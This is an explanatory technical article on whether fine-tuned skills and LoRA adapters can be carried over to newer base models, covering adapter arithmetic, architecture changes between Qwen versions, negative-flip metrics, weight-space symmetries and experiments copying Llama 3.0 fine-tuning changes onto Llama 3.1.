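# Do Learned Skills and Fine-Tunes Carry Over to New AI Models?

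## What a fine-tune is and what a new base model changes

Fine-tuning is the further training of a general AI model for a particular task, style or user. A company might fine-tune a language model to turn questions into database queries or to summarise conversations, and a phone might fine-tune one to tag films the way its owner does. The resulting skill is a set of numbers fitted to that particular general model. Developers replace their general models every few months, and the skills built on the old one may carry over, carry over in part, or have to be learned again. This affects the cost of maintaining fine-tuned models and how quickly a skill learned by one AI instance can pass to all the others, a process known as broadcast.

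### The base model

The general model underneath a fine-tune is its base model. The base model is a language model, a neural network that reads text and computes the probability of each possible next token. Tokens are words, parts of words, or punctuation marks. A model's vocabulary is the list of all the tokens it can read or write, and a token's id is its number in that list.

The network first looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token id. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and in the usual design every layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part. Attention moves information between tokens. For each token, the layer computes a query, a key and a value, multiplying the token's vector by a separate matrix for each. It compares the query with the keys of the tokens so far to get a set of proportions, then mixes those tokens' values in those proportions. A fourth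 matrix turns the mixture back into a vector of the original width. The feed-forward part then processes each token's vector separately, using three more matrices to widen it and narrow it again.

The entries of all these matrices are the model's weights. Training adjusts them in many small steps so that the model gives a higher probability to the text that actually came next. Qwen, the Alibaba team behind a widely used family of open models, publishes the dimensions of each model in a configuration file. Its small model Qwen3-1.7B has 28 layers, vectors of 2,048 numbers, a vocabulary of 151,936 entries and about 1.7 billion weights.

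### The fine-tune

Fine-tuning continues a base model's training on fewer, more specific examples, such as articles paired with their summaries. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) writes the fine-tuned weights as Φ₀ + ΔΦ, where Φ₀ is the base weights and ΔΦ is the change from fine-tuning. Other papers call this change a diff vector, a task vector or a delta.

If training may alter every weight, the weight change has as many entries as the model. That gets expensive. One copy of GPT-3, OpenAI's model with 175 billion weights, takes up 350 GB, so a hundred full fine-tunes of it would take up 35 TB. Hu and colleagues therefore proposed low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves the base weights alone and trains a small addition to them. Take a weight matrix W with d rows and k columns, and let x be the vector that comes in. With LoRA the matrix's output becomes

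output = Wx + BAx

where B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The number r is the rank, and it is far smaller than d or k. The product BA has the same shape as W, but it can change the output in at most r independent directions. Hu and colleagues' hypothesis was that adapting a model to a task needs no more than that. Training begins with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so that BA is zero and the model starts out behaving exactly like its base. (A constant factor also scales BAx, which matters little here.)

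The B and A matrices together form an adapter. An operator can add BA to W permanently, subtract it later, or keep one base model in memory and swap adapters in and out. In Hu and colleagues' GPT-3 example, which uses rank 4 and adapts only the query and value matrices, each adapter takes 35 MB. The base model and a hundred adapters fit in about 354 GB.

An adapter adds r × (d + k) parameters for each matrix it adapts. In Qwen3-1.7B the query and output matrices measure 2,048 by 2,048, the key and value matrices 2,048 by 1,024, and the three feed-forward matrices 2,048 by 6,144. Adding d + k over all seven gives 38,912 per layer. At rank 16, over 28 layers, that makes 16 × 38,912 × 28 = 17,432,576 parameters, about one per cent of the base model. At two bytes each, they take up 35 MB, the figure *Heirloom* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) gives for the personal adapters in its study of phones.

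The adapter is easy to store and send, but it is only one of the two terms in the sum. Training fits BA to correct the output of one particular W, for the vectors x that the earlier layers produce. A different base model changes both W and x.

### Refreshes and generation upgrades

*MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) lists many reasons developers change a base model: better training methods, new architectures, longer inputs, more or cleaner data, a larger vocabulary, and more training. According to the paper, every task adapter then needs retraining. *ReLoRA* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) estimates that if retraining each adapter takes four hours on one data-centre GPU, a provider with 2,000 adapters needs about 8,000 GPU-hours for each update of the base model.

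How much of an old adapter can still be attached to a new base model depends on what the developer changed. A refresh is a new version with different weights but the same architecture and vocabulary. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 is a refresh of Qwen3-4B, since both have 36 layers of the same type and the same 151,936 vocabulary entries. Xu and colleagues write the refreshed base as Θ + ΔΘ, the old weights plus the developer's change. Adding the old adapter's weight change ΔΘᵢ gives Θ + ΔΘ + ΔΘᵢ. Every matrix has the right shape, so the software loads the adapter without an error. But the two changes came from separate training runs and are not guaranteed to work together.

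A new generation's base model differs from the old one in its layers, sizes or vocabulary. All three change between Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3.5-2B, according to Qwen's published figures.

| | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3.5-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 28 | 24 |
| Layers with ordinary attention | 28 | 6 |
| Layers with linear attention | 0 | 18 |
| Width of the vectors | 2,048 | 2,048 |
| Width inside the feed-forward part | 6,144 | 6,144 |
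| Query heads in ordinary attention | 16 of size 128 | 8 of size 256 |
| Key and value heads in ordinary attention | 8 of size 128 | 2 of size 256 |
| Vocabulary | 151,936 | 248,320 |

Two rows of the table need explaining. Ordinary attention keeps the key and value of every earlier token and compares the current token's query with all the keys, so the work per token grows with the length of the text. A linear-attention layer instead keeps a fixed-size summary and updates it as each token arrives. Heads are slices of the query, key and value vectors, and the layer does the comparing and mixing separately for each slice.

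An old adapter that covers all seven matrices in each of the 28 layers consists of 196 pairs of B and A. Someone might try to attach it to the new model by matching each new layer with one old layer.

The old model has four more layers than the new one, so 28 pairs have no matching layer. It is unclear which four layers to drop, since layer 10 of the old model may not do the same job as layer 10 of the new one. Three in four of the new layers use linear attention and lack the separate query, key and value matrices that the old pairs were made for, so another 54 pairs have no matching matrix. In the code of vLLM, a program for running language models, such a layer has one joint input matrix for query, key and value, further input matrices labelled z, b and a, and an output matrix. In the six layers that still use ordinary attention, the key and value matrices put out 512 numbers instead of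 1,024, so 12 more pairs have the wrong shape. In total, at least 94 of the 196 pairs cannot be attached to the new model.

The feed-forward matrices are the same size as before. The adapter's pairs for these matrices, across 24 layers, hold about 9.4 million of its 17.4 million parameters, and all of these would load. The output matrices of the attention parts also match in size, though in 18 layers they now follow a different computation. Matching dimensions only make loading possible. As Chen and colleagues note, a matrix that keeps its size now sits in a different network, and the vectors that reach it may no longer resemble those of the original training.

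The larger vocabulary causes different problems. An adapter on the layers has no entries for individual tokens, so its shape does not depend on the vocabulary size. But the token ids have changed, and the same sentence may be split into different tokens and enter the network as different vectors. If a fine-tune also changed the table of token vectors, those changes are stored under ids that now refer to different tokens. Qwen trained the control tokens of Qwen3.5-2B's base version in advance, partly so that people who use LoRA can leave that table unchanged. The two models' outputs are also harder to compare, because the old model produces 151,936 probabilities and the new one 248,320, and the same position in the two lists may stand for different tokens.

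Version numbers are a poor guide to which kind of change has taken place. Qwen3.5 was a new generation in the sense used here, but Qwen3.6 has the same architecture as Qwen3.5's mixture-of-experts models. NVIDIA's documentation page *Qwen 3.5 / 3.6* confirms that NVIDIA's conversion tool handles Qwen3.6 with no change to the code. Microsoft's move from Phi-3.5-mini to Phi-4-mini falls between these two cases. Phi-4-mini kept 32 layers and the same vector width, but regrouped the attention heads and enlarged the vocabulary from 32,064 to 200,064 entries. That makes it a generation upgrade, although some of an old adapter's matrices still have a counterpart of the same shape.

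### What can carry over

The weights are only one record of a skill. There are four things that a developer can take from the old model to the new:

- The weight change. Copying means adding it to the new base model as it stands, which requires matching shapes. Conversion means computing from the old adapter, by a formula and without task training, an adapter that fits the new model. It needs some rule for deciding which old matrix corresponds to which new one.
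- The old model's behaviour. In distillation, the developer runs the old fine-tuned model on a set of inputs and trains the new model to reproduce its outputs. The old model has to be still available, but nobody needs to know the correct answers.
- The training data. Data replay means training the new model again on stored examples or on records of past experience. It does not require the old model at all, provided that someone kept the data.
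- A written account of the skill. A text skill is a file of instructions or lessons that a model reads when it works, with no change to its weights. Any model that can read the file can use it, but only for what words can convey, and the text takes up part of the model's input each time.

The choice often depends on what is left from the original fine-tuning. Someone who downloads an adapter from the internet may have only the weights. A phone may still have the film descriptions its owner tagged but have deleted the tags for privacy. Chen and colleagues distinguish between having inputs with labels (the correct answers, here the tags), having only inputs, and having neither. With labels, the phone can retrain. Otherwise, it can still query the old model, which remains on the device until the change is complete.

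### Measuring success

The simplest test is to compare the new model's accuracy on the task with that of the old fine-tune. If accuracy has not fallen, the user has lost nothing on average. But this test can be easy to pass, because a better base model may do well at the task without the old skill. It helps to know how the new base model scores without any fine-tuning, and even more to know how it scores after ordinary retraining on the original examples. Suppose the old fine-tune gets 70 per cent of the test questions right, the transferred one 72 and a retrained one 80. The transfer has then preserved the old accuracy but gained only 2 percentage points, while retraining gained 10.

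Average scores also don't show which answers have changed. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) introduced the term "negative flip" for an item that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. A positive flip is the reverse. The paper is about image recognition, and its example is photo software whose improved version makes new mistakes on old photos. Users notice such mistakes even when the total number of mistakes has fallen, and other software that relied on the old answers may break.

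Suppose an old model answers 600 of a test's 1,000 questions correctly and a new model answers 650. If the new model fixes 140 old mistakes and gets 90 questions wrong that the old one got right, accuracy has risen by five percentage points and there are 90 negative flips. Papers turn this count into a rate in two ways. Yan and colleagues, followed by Echterhoff and colleagues, divide by all the questions, which gives 9 per cent. Chen and colleagues and *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) divide by the questions that the old model got right, which gives 15 per cent. The two rates can't be compared directly, but multiplying the 15 per cent by the old model's accuracy of 0.6 converts it to the 9 per cent.

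Neither rate means much without the accuracy beside it, because keeping the old model unchanged produces no negative flips but also no improvement. Yan and colleagues also point out that a model with few errors has little room for flips, so they define a relative rate. It divides the negative flip rate, 9 per cent in the example, by the old model's accuracy times the new model's error rate. That product is 0.6 × 0.35, or 21 per cent, which is the share of negative flips expected if the two models' errors were independent. The relative rate is about 0.43.

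Any retraining causes some flips. Two training runs on the same data can produce models with quite different weights and equal error rates, but with errors on different items. Retraining on the full original data is therefore a strong standard for accuracy, but not necessarily for consistency. If a model draws its answers partly at random, some flips will also be due to chance, which is a reason to test with settings that make the answers reproducible.

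Summaries and other free text are rarely just right or wrong, so Echterhoff and colleagues score both models' outputs by their similarity to a reference text. They then report the share of items on which the score falls and the average size of the fall. For multiple-choice questions, they also propose a stricter count that includes questions both models get wrong with different answers. They reason that people learn to work around a model's mistakes, so replacing an old mistake with a new one also causes problems.

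None of these measures includes time. Xu and colleagues add one that does, called time-to-readiness. It measures the hours or minutes from when the new base model is complete until the adapted model reaches a required quality.

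## Theory: when one network's weight change fits another

A weight change may load onto a refreshed base model without bringing the old skill, because the same position in the weights can do a different job in each model. This can happen even when two networks give the same answer to every input. A change that teaches one of them a skill can then damage the other.

### The same function with its units swapped

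Take a network with one input, x, and two units. The function relu(x) equals x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. Network A computes

2·relu(x) + 3·relu(−x)

so one unit responds to positive inputs and the other to negative inputs. Suppose a developer wants the answer 3 at both x = 1 and x = −1. Network A already gives 3 at x = −1, but only 2 at x = 1. Fine-tuning adds 1 to its first output weight, which corrects the answer.

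Network B computes 3·relu(−x) + 2·relu(x), which is the same function with the units swapped, so A and B give the same answer for every input. But B's first output weight belongs to the unit for negative inputs, so adding the same change there makes the right answer wrong without correcting the wrong one.

| Network | Output weights | Answer at x = 1 | Answer at x = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 3 | 2 | 3 |
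| A after fine-tuning | 3, 3 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 3, 2 | 2 | 3 |
| B with the change copied | 4, 2 | 2 | 4 |
| B with the change's entries swapped | 3, 3 | 3 | 3 |

The change works on B once its entries swap places in the same way as the units.

Larger networks have the same freedom, known as permutation symmetry. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) gives the general rule. Let W and b be the weights and biases of one layer, V the weights of the next, and P a matrix that reorders the units between them. Then PW, Pb and VPᵀ compute exactly the same function as W, b and V. A weight change must be reordered the same way, so ΔW becomes PΔW. By the paper's count, a network with three layers of 512 units has about 10³⁴⁹⁸ equivalent orderings, and ResNet-50, a common image classifier, has about 10⁵⁵¹⁰⁹. Only the random seed determines which one a training run ends up with.

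Transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, have further symmetries. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) list them by component in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*. The units of a feed-forward part can change order, and so can the heads of an attention part. Inside a head, only the product of the query and key matrices affects the attention scores, so many pairs of matrices give the same scores.

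### Linear mode connectivity

One way to check whether two networks use matching positions is to average their weights. In the example, A and B give identical outputs, but A's input weights are 1 and −1, and B's are −1 and 1. Both input weights average to 0, and the averaged network outputs 0 for every x.

The general version of this check uses the loss, a number that measures how far a model's outputs are from the right ones. Training lowers it. Let θ and θ′ be the two sets of weights and let α run from 0 to 1. The loss barrier is

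the highest value of L(αθ + (1−α)θ′), minus the average of L(θ) and L(θ′).

Two networks have linear mode connectivity if the barrier is about zero, meaning the loss does not rise along the straight line between them.

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, tested when image classifiers acquire this property. They trained a network for some number of steps, made two copies, and finished training each copy with its own random ordering and distortion of the images. They then measured the error at 30 points on the line between the finished copies. When the copies separated at the very start, the error rose to the level of random guessing for all but the smallest network, even though both copies had started from identical weights. When they separated later, this rise nearly disappeared. The split had to come 3 per cent of the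 way through training for ResNet-20 on small images, and 20 per cent for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a much larger image collection. For two of the networks, the researchers also trained the late copies for a full-length run after the split. The result was the same, so the shorter training time after a late split did not explain it.

This is the main reason to expect copying to work between models with a shared training history. A refresh that continues training from the old weights resembles a copy that separated late, while a base model trained from new random weights shares no training steps with the old one. The analogy is imperfect because the two copies were trained on the same images, whereas developers often refresh a model to use new data. Ainsworth and colleagues also cite Juneja and colleagues (2022), who found that even fine-tunes of a single model were not always linearly connected.

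The clearest evidence that a shared starting point makes weight changes compatible comes from *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* by Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022). They fine-tuned one base model separately on several tasks, then added the combined weight changes to the base, scaled by a factor λ. With two image tasks, the combined model kept on average 98.9 per cent of the accuracy of the separate fine-tunes. With all eight tasks, the best combined model kept 91.2 per cent. They also fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic comments and subtracted the resulting change from the base, which reduced toxic outputs from 4.8 to 0.8 per cent. A random change of the same size in each layer had no effect, so the skill depends on the direction of the change. All these changes were applied to the base they came from, so the experiments provide little evidence about a different base.

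For networks with no shared history, Ainsworth and colleagues looked for a reordering that would remove the barrier. Finding the best reordering is computationally intractable, but their approximate method runs in seconds to minutes. It reduced the barrier to zero between wide, independently trained ResNets on small images. On ImageNet it removed only 67 per cent of the barrier, and it failed to connect narrow networks. They also constructed a pair of networks that no reordering can connect, though ordinary training may never produce one. Theus and colleagues used the wider set of transformer symmetries and found paths with little or no barrier between independently trained GPT-2 models. These models are small by current standards, and each pair had learned the same task. The results suggest that separate training runs can reach much the same solution in different coordinates, but they don't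 show that this holds for two commercial models trained years apart on different data.

### When an old change lowers the new loss

A low barrier between two base models does not guarantee that a weight change will carry over, because the change leads away from the line between them. A more direct approach is to estimate what the change does to the new model's loss. Let θ′ now be the new base weights, L the loss on examples of the old task, and δ the old weight change. The gradient g′ lists, for every weight, how steeply L rises as that weight increases. The matrix H′ describes how those slopes themselves change. For a small δ,

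L(θ′ + δ) ≈ L(θ′) + g′·δ + ½ δᵀH′δ

where g′·δ means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products.

Suppose the old fine-tuning was a single training step of size η against the old model's gradient g. Then δ = −ηg, and the new model's loss changes by about

−η (g′·g) + ½ η² (gᵀH′g).

The left-hand term lowers the loss if g′·g is positive, which means that the two models' gradients are broadly similar in which weights they would raise and which they would lower. The right-hand term normally raises the loss, because the loss usually curves upwards, and it grows with the square of the step. Halving the change therefore halves the reduction from the left-hand term but removes three quarters of the increase from the right-hand term. Where the curvature is positive, the old change helps as long as η is below 2(g′·g)/(gᵀH′g).

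The two-unit networks illustrate both terms. The loss is half the sum of the squared errors at x = 1 and x = −1, which is ½ for both networks. The gradient with respect to the two output weights is (−1, 0) for A and (0, −1) for B. The old change, (1, 0), is one step of size 1 against A's gradient. The dot product of the two gradients is zero, so the gradient term does not lower B's loss, and the curvature term raises it from ½ to 1. If the entries of the change are swapped, the gradient term lowers B's loss by 1 and the curvature term raises it by ½, so the loss falls to zero.

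For a refresh, the new weights are θ + Δ, where Δ is the developer's change, and the new gradient g′ is approximately g + HΔ, where H is the old model's curvature matrix. The two gradients stay close if Δ is small or moves the weights in directions that hardly affect the gradient for this task. If the new base model has already learned the task, g′ is close to zero. Adding the old fine-tune's weight change then has little left to improve, but the curvature term still raises the loss, so copying an old skill to a better base model can make that model worse.

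*Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-Trained Models* (Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues, 2025) uses the expansion to filter the old weight change. The method computes the new model's gradient on a few labelled examples and keeps only the entries of the old change whose sign is opposite to the gradient's. Every remaining product in g′·δ is then zero or negative, so a small enough step cannot raise the loss. When there are few examples, it sets the sign of each gradient entry by majority vote across them. If each example independently gives the right sign with probability p, the majority of N examples is right with probability at least 1 − exp(−2N(p − ½)²). For p = 0.7 and 20 examples, this lower bound is about 80 per cent.

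The argument is weakest in assuming that the weight change is small. Rinaldi and colleagues trained their own fine-tunes for 2,000 steps, not one. The total change is a sum of many steps, each against a gradient at a different point, and it may be too large for the expansion to describe.

### When the adapter's inputs rotate

For an adapter, it is possible to see exactly what goes wrong in a single matrix. In the adapter's term BAx, each row of A measures how far x extends in one particular direction. Suppose the new model's activations, the vectors passing between its layers, are rotated versions of the old ones: x′ = Rx, where R is a rotation and so RᵀR = I. The copied adapter then computes BARx, which measures the wrong directions. Replacing A with ARᵀ repairs it, because

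ARᵀx′ = ARᵀRx = Ax.

In two dimensions, let A = (1, 0), which picks out the first coordinate, and let x = (1, 0)ᵀ, so Ax = 1. A quarter turn R moves x to (0, 1)ᵀ, and the old A now gives 0. The corrected matrix, ARᵀ = (0, 1), gives 1 again. Some adapted matrices, such as the output matrix of an attention layer, also produce their results in the rotated space, so their B must become RB.

Such rotations can occur without changing the model's behaviour. In a transformer, each layer adds its output to a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. Many current models apply RMSNorm, which rescales this vector to a standard length, before a layer uses it. A rotation does not change lengths, so rotating all the matrices connected to the residual stream together leaves the model's output exactly the same, as *QuaRot* (2024) and *ARO* (2026) both explain. Nothing therefore makes a new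 training run from random weights arrive at the old axes.

In practice, RMSNorm also multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor, and the coordinates can be rotated freely only after those factors are moved into the neighbouring matrices. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (Sweeney, 2026) shows that if the factors stay in place and differ between coordinates, the coordinates can only be reordered and have their signs flipped. Sweeney tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B with an adapter that classifies the sentiment of film reviews with 0.945 accuracy. After the base model's coordinates were scrambled, an adapter converted with the correct order and signs scored 0.944. With the correct order but no sign flips, it scored 0.523, no better than the base model without an adapter.

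That test used a transformation Sweeney had chosen himself, but he also compared models that developers had released. Among descendants of the same Qwen2.5 base, 96.2 to 100 per cent of coordinates had stayed in place. Qwen2 and Qwen2.5 came from separate pretraining runs. Between them, no reordering of coordinates with sign flips predicted the new activations on fresh text, and only small subsets of coordinates had a stable partner. A refresh may continue the old model's training or start again from random weights, and theory gives a reason to expect copying to work only when training continues.

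If the two models have different widths, R can't be square, so Theus and colleagues replace it with a rectangular matrix Q whose columns are perpendicular and have length 1. If the new model is wider, x′ = Qx and QᵀQ = I, so AQᵀ works just as ARᵀ did. If the new model is narrower, some directions are lost, and the conversion is exact only if the adapter did not use them.

Two real models will rarely differ by an exact rotation, but a converter can still fit the matrix M that best recovers the old activations x from the new activations x′, so that x ≈ Mx′, and use AM in place of A. The resulting error in Ax is A(x − Mx′). A rank-16 adapter on vectors of 2,048 numbers depends on only 16 directions, so M can be inaccurate in most directions without harming this adapter. The new model does need to represent those 16 directions in a form that a matrix can extract.

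### Do large models converge on the same representations?

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose a hypothesis that would make such a matrix likely even between models with no common history. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, they suggest that neural networks trained on different data, for different purposes, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. A representation here is the vector that a model computes for an input. They compare models using the distances between these vectors, which do not depend on the choice of axes.

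Their main measure lists the nearest neighbours of each item in a collection, as represented in two models, and counts how many appear on both lists. Among 78 image models, those that did well on more tasks had more neighbours in common with each other. The researchers then compared language models with image models, using Wikipedia pictures and their captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely its neighbours among the captions matched an image model's neighbours among the pictures.

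They also cite model-stitching experiments, which are closer to what a converter has to do. Lenc and Vedaldi (2015) joined the early layers of one image network to the later layers of another through a simple trained layer, and the combination performed well. The early layers were easier to exchange than the later ones.

Huh and colleagues suggest that convergence happens because fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, and because larger models are more likely to be able to express the best one. Either would make successive generations of language models more alike.

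The critics question how much of the measured similarity is real. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two ways larger models get higher scores by chance. With a fixed number of test items, some measures give higher scores to wider models even when the vectors are unrelated. Researchers also usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, so deeper models have more chances of a high score. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions among the pictures, recalculated the scores, and counted only the similarity beyond what shuffled pairs produce.

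Across 204 pairs of image and language models, the correction weakened the trend in measures that compare the whole arrangement of the vectors. The correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to image models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for centred kernel alignment (CKA), a widely used measure. It fell from 0.89 to 0.39 for Procrustes distance, which measures how well the best rotation maps one set of vectors onto the other. When similarity was measured by shared neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which items are close to each other, but not on the distances between them.

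Others have since disputed both halves of that conclusion. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) reports that the overlap in neighbours collapses on larger test collections, which would mean that models share only a coarse structure. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that this is at least partly an effect of collection size, because an item's ten nearest neighbours lie closer to it in a larger collection and the test therefore compares finer detail. When they increased the number of neighbours along with the collection, the overlap stayed nearly stable in several of their tests. They also argue that the correction for the best pair of layers can itself remove a real trend. When they compared fixed layers instead, CKA still rose with language model size after correction. They consider it an open question whether the whole arrangement converges. *Representation Alignment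 Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but finds no consensus on what the models are converging to.

For the transfer of skills, the dispute over distances matters more than the agreement on neighbours. If a new model stretches one region of its space and squeezes another, every item can keep its nearest neighbours even though no single rotation maps the old vectors onto the new ones. But most of these studies compare language models with image models, which is harder than comparing two language models from the same developer. An adapter also needs only a few directions to match, so the overall similarity between two models, whether low or high, does not settle whether an adapter will convert well.

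Similar representations would not make two models' weights interchangeable. Huh and colleagues note that models with different architectures may have incompatible weight spaces. Even a perfect map between the models' activations does not determine which layer of the new model should receive the changes from a given layer of the old one.

### What theory leaves to experiment

The expansion shows that a weight change must be small, but only testing can show whether a given fine-tune is small enough. Theory also doesn't specify how much further a base model can be trained before its gradients stop agreeing with the old ones. *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer* (Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) examined this with checkpoints from a single pretraining run and found that copying worked best between linearly connected models. For separately trained models, researchers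 still need to measure how much of a skill survives an approximate conversion, such as the reordering of weight changes that Rinaldi, Capitani and colleagues (2025) propose in *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release*.

All of these arguments also concern the average loss, so none of them rules out negative flips.

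## Experiments that copy the weight change to a newer version

The most direct experiment adds an old fine-tune's weight change to a newer base model and tests the result without further training. Several research groups have tried this on open models whose developers publish both the base and fine-tuned weights. The new base model usually gains most of the old skill, but it tends to perform only as well as the old fine-tune, even when the developer's own fine-tune of the new base model does much better.

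### From Llama 3.0 to Llama 3.1

In 2024 Meta released Llama 3.0 and then an update, Llama 3.1. Each came as a base model and as an Instruct model, which Meta had fine-tuned to answer questions and follow instructions. Lin and colleagues used the versions with 8 billion weights. They subtracted the weights of the 3.0 base from those of 3.0 Instruct and added the difference to the 3.1 base. They also did the reverse, adding the difference from 3.1 to the 3.0 base. Their tests, scored as percentages, included GSM8K (school maths problems), MATH (competition problems), GPQA (graduate-level science questions), MMLU (questions on 57 subjects) and IFEval (explicit instructions, such as a length limit).

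| Model | GSM8K | MATH | GPQA | MMLU | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.0 base | 55.6 | 17.3 | 22.3 | 66.7 | 34.5 |
| Llama 3.0 Instruct | 81.1 | 28.8 | 31.5 | 64.9 | 76.6 |
| Llama 3.0 base + change from 3.1 | 82.8 | 44.7 | 25.9 | 70.0 | 76.6 |
| Llama 3.1 base | 56.6 | 19.3 | 21.9 | 66.8 | 36.4 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 86.5 | 50.3 | 31.3 | 72.9 | 80.5 |
| Llama 3.1 base + change from 3.0 | 79.8 | 29.9 | 32.6 | 65.1 | 83.3 |

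Adding the old weight change to the 3.1 base raised its GSM8K score from 56.6 to 79.8. Its IFEval score rose from 36.4 to 83.3, slightly above that of Meta's own 3.1 Instruct. On MATH, however, the resulting model scored only 29.9, about the same as the old Instruct model's 28.8 and far below 3.1 Instruct's 50.3.

The two base models score within two points of each other on every test, so most of the improvement from 3.0 Instruct to 3.1 Instruct must come from Meta's better fine-tuning, which the 3.0 weight change can't contain. Copying in the other direction supports this explanation. With the 3.1 weight change, the 3.0 base model scored 44.7 on MATH, well above 3.0 Instruct. MMLU shows the same pattern. The 3.0 change even lowered the 3.1 base model's MMLU score from 66.8 to 65.1, close to 3.0 Instruct's 64.9. GPQA is an exception, since the 3.1 change brought the 3.0 base model only to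 25.9.

Cao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ParamΔ for Direct Weight Mixing*, ran the same experiment at Meta with twelve tests and added the Llama models with 70 billion weights. They report that the 70B model with the copied weight change reached about 95 per cent of the average performance of the new 3.1 Instruct model. The old 70B Instruct model also reaches 95 per cent, so the copied change brought no improvement on this average. Over the twelve tests, the old Instruct model averages 76.2, the model with the copied change 75.9 and the new Instruct model 80.1. For the 8B models, the averages in the same order are 58.9, 59.9 and 66.3.

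Cao and colleagues propose a formula for predicting the result:

copied model's score ≈ new base's score + (old fine-tune's score − old base's score)

They find that the formula explains over 99 per cent of the variation in the actual scores, and conclude that the skill transfers with a loss of only about 2 per cent. But scores on these tests range from almost zero to over 90, so any reasonable prediction would explain most of the variation. Their Llama table supports the simpler guess that the copied model will score the same as the old Instruct model. In the 22 cases where the table has all the scores the formula needs, this guess is off by an average of 1.6 points and the formula by 4.9. On MATH, for example, the 70B base scored 27.5 in version 3.0 but 16.2 in version 3.1, so the formula predicts 38.7 for the copied model. It scored 49.8, almost exactly the old Instruct model's 50.0.

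Base models can score badly simply because they don't answer in the form the test expects. The Llama 3.1 70B base model scores 1.3 per cent on GSM8K, and its Instruct version scores 95.4 per cent. Fine-tuning removes this problem, which may be why the base model's own score has so little effect on the result.

Copying is more useful when the new base model knows something that the old fine-tune does not. To test this, Cao and colleagues wrote a biography of an imaginary scientist, Dr. Fantasy, and trained the 8B and 70B Llama 3.1 base models further on it. They then added the weight change from Llama 3.1 Instruct. Both resulting models correctly answered 76.7 per cent of 60 questions about the biography, while the official Instruct models answered none correctly. Most general scores stayed within a few points of the official ones, but the 8B model fell from 69.5 to 60.4 on a programming test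 and from 67.9 to 56.5 on a test of calling software tools. The update to the base models was very small, with 125 training steps for the 8B model and 60 for the 70B.

### Languages and medicine

Most organisations that fine-tune a model want it to do something the official Instruct version does badly. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.0 Instruct separately on Malagasy, Sinhala and Turkish, using roughly 15,000 examples for each language. They added each weight change to Llama 3.1 Instruct and tested the models on Global MMLU, a multilingual version of MMLU.

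| Model | Malagasy | Sinhala | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.0 Instruct | 23.1 | 23.3 | 30.8 |
| Llama 3.0 Instruct, fine-tuned | 30.8 | 29.0 | 43.2 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 27.6 | 33.0 | 27.7 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct + change from 3.0 | 32.3 | 32.3 | 43.2 |

In Turkish, the model with the copied weight change scored the same as the old fine-tune, 15.5 points above Llama 3.1 Instruct. In Sinhala, Llama 3.1 Instruct was already better than the old fine-tune, and copying the weight change lowered its score by 0.7 points. The loss expansion predicts this for a model that has already learned the task. It is therefore worth testing, before copying anything, whether the new model still does worse than the old fine-tune. Lin and colleagues did not retrain Llama 3.1 on the three languages, so it is unclear how much better retraining would have been than copying.

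Cao and colleagues tested a company's published medical fine-tune of the Llama 3.0 8B base. It averaged 93.0 on six medical subjects, and when they copied its weight change to Llama 3.1, the average was 89.8. The copied model kept about four fifths of the specialist's lead over Llama 3.0 Instruct, which averages 77.5. They also tried adding half of the medical change and half of the change from Llama 3.1 Instruct, which raised the MATH score from 24.4 to 40.8 but lowered the medical average to 84.1. An operator can therefore add some of the developer's newer general skills but loses some of the specialist skill.

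### How far the base model can move

The idea of moving a weight change between related models is slightly older than these experiments. *GIFT* (2026) traces it to two papers from 2024, *RE-Adapt* and *Chat Vector*. Both added the weight difference between an Instruct model and its base to a base model that had been trained further in another field or language.

Later in 2024, Khan, Li and colleagues applied the idea to adapters and base model updates in *PortLLM*. They simulated an update by training Mistral-7B, an open model, on OpenOrca, a collection of instructions and answers. They then attached adapters trained on the original Mistral-7B for seven tasks. On six tasks, the old adapter came within 1.1 points of one retrained on the updated model. On the seventh, GSM8K, the old adapter scored 41.3 and the retrained one 35.0. Merging an adapter took about 30 seconds of GPU time, while training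 one to classify the sentiment of film reviews took about 41 GPU-hours.

Khan and colleagues explain this success by arguing that the difference between the old adapter's weight change and the retrained one's is negligible. Their evidence is that the updated model's weights with the old adapter added are 79 to 194 times larger than this difference, by the usual measure of a matrix's size. But an adapter is also tiny compared with the whole model, so the same reasoning would make the adapter negligible too. The explanation would need to compare the difference with the adapter's own weight change.

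The simulated update was also modest, because in the main experiments Khan and colleagues trained it as an adapter of rank 64. They also tried updating all the weights on the same data, and the old adapters still helped on all seven tasks, but they did not report results for retrained adapters for comparison.

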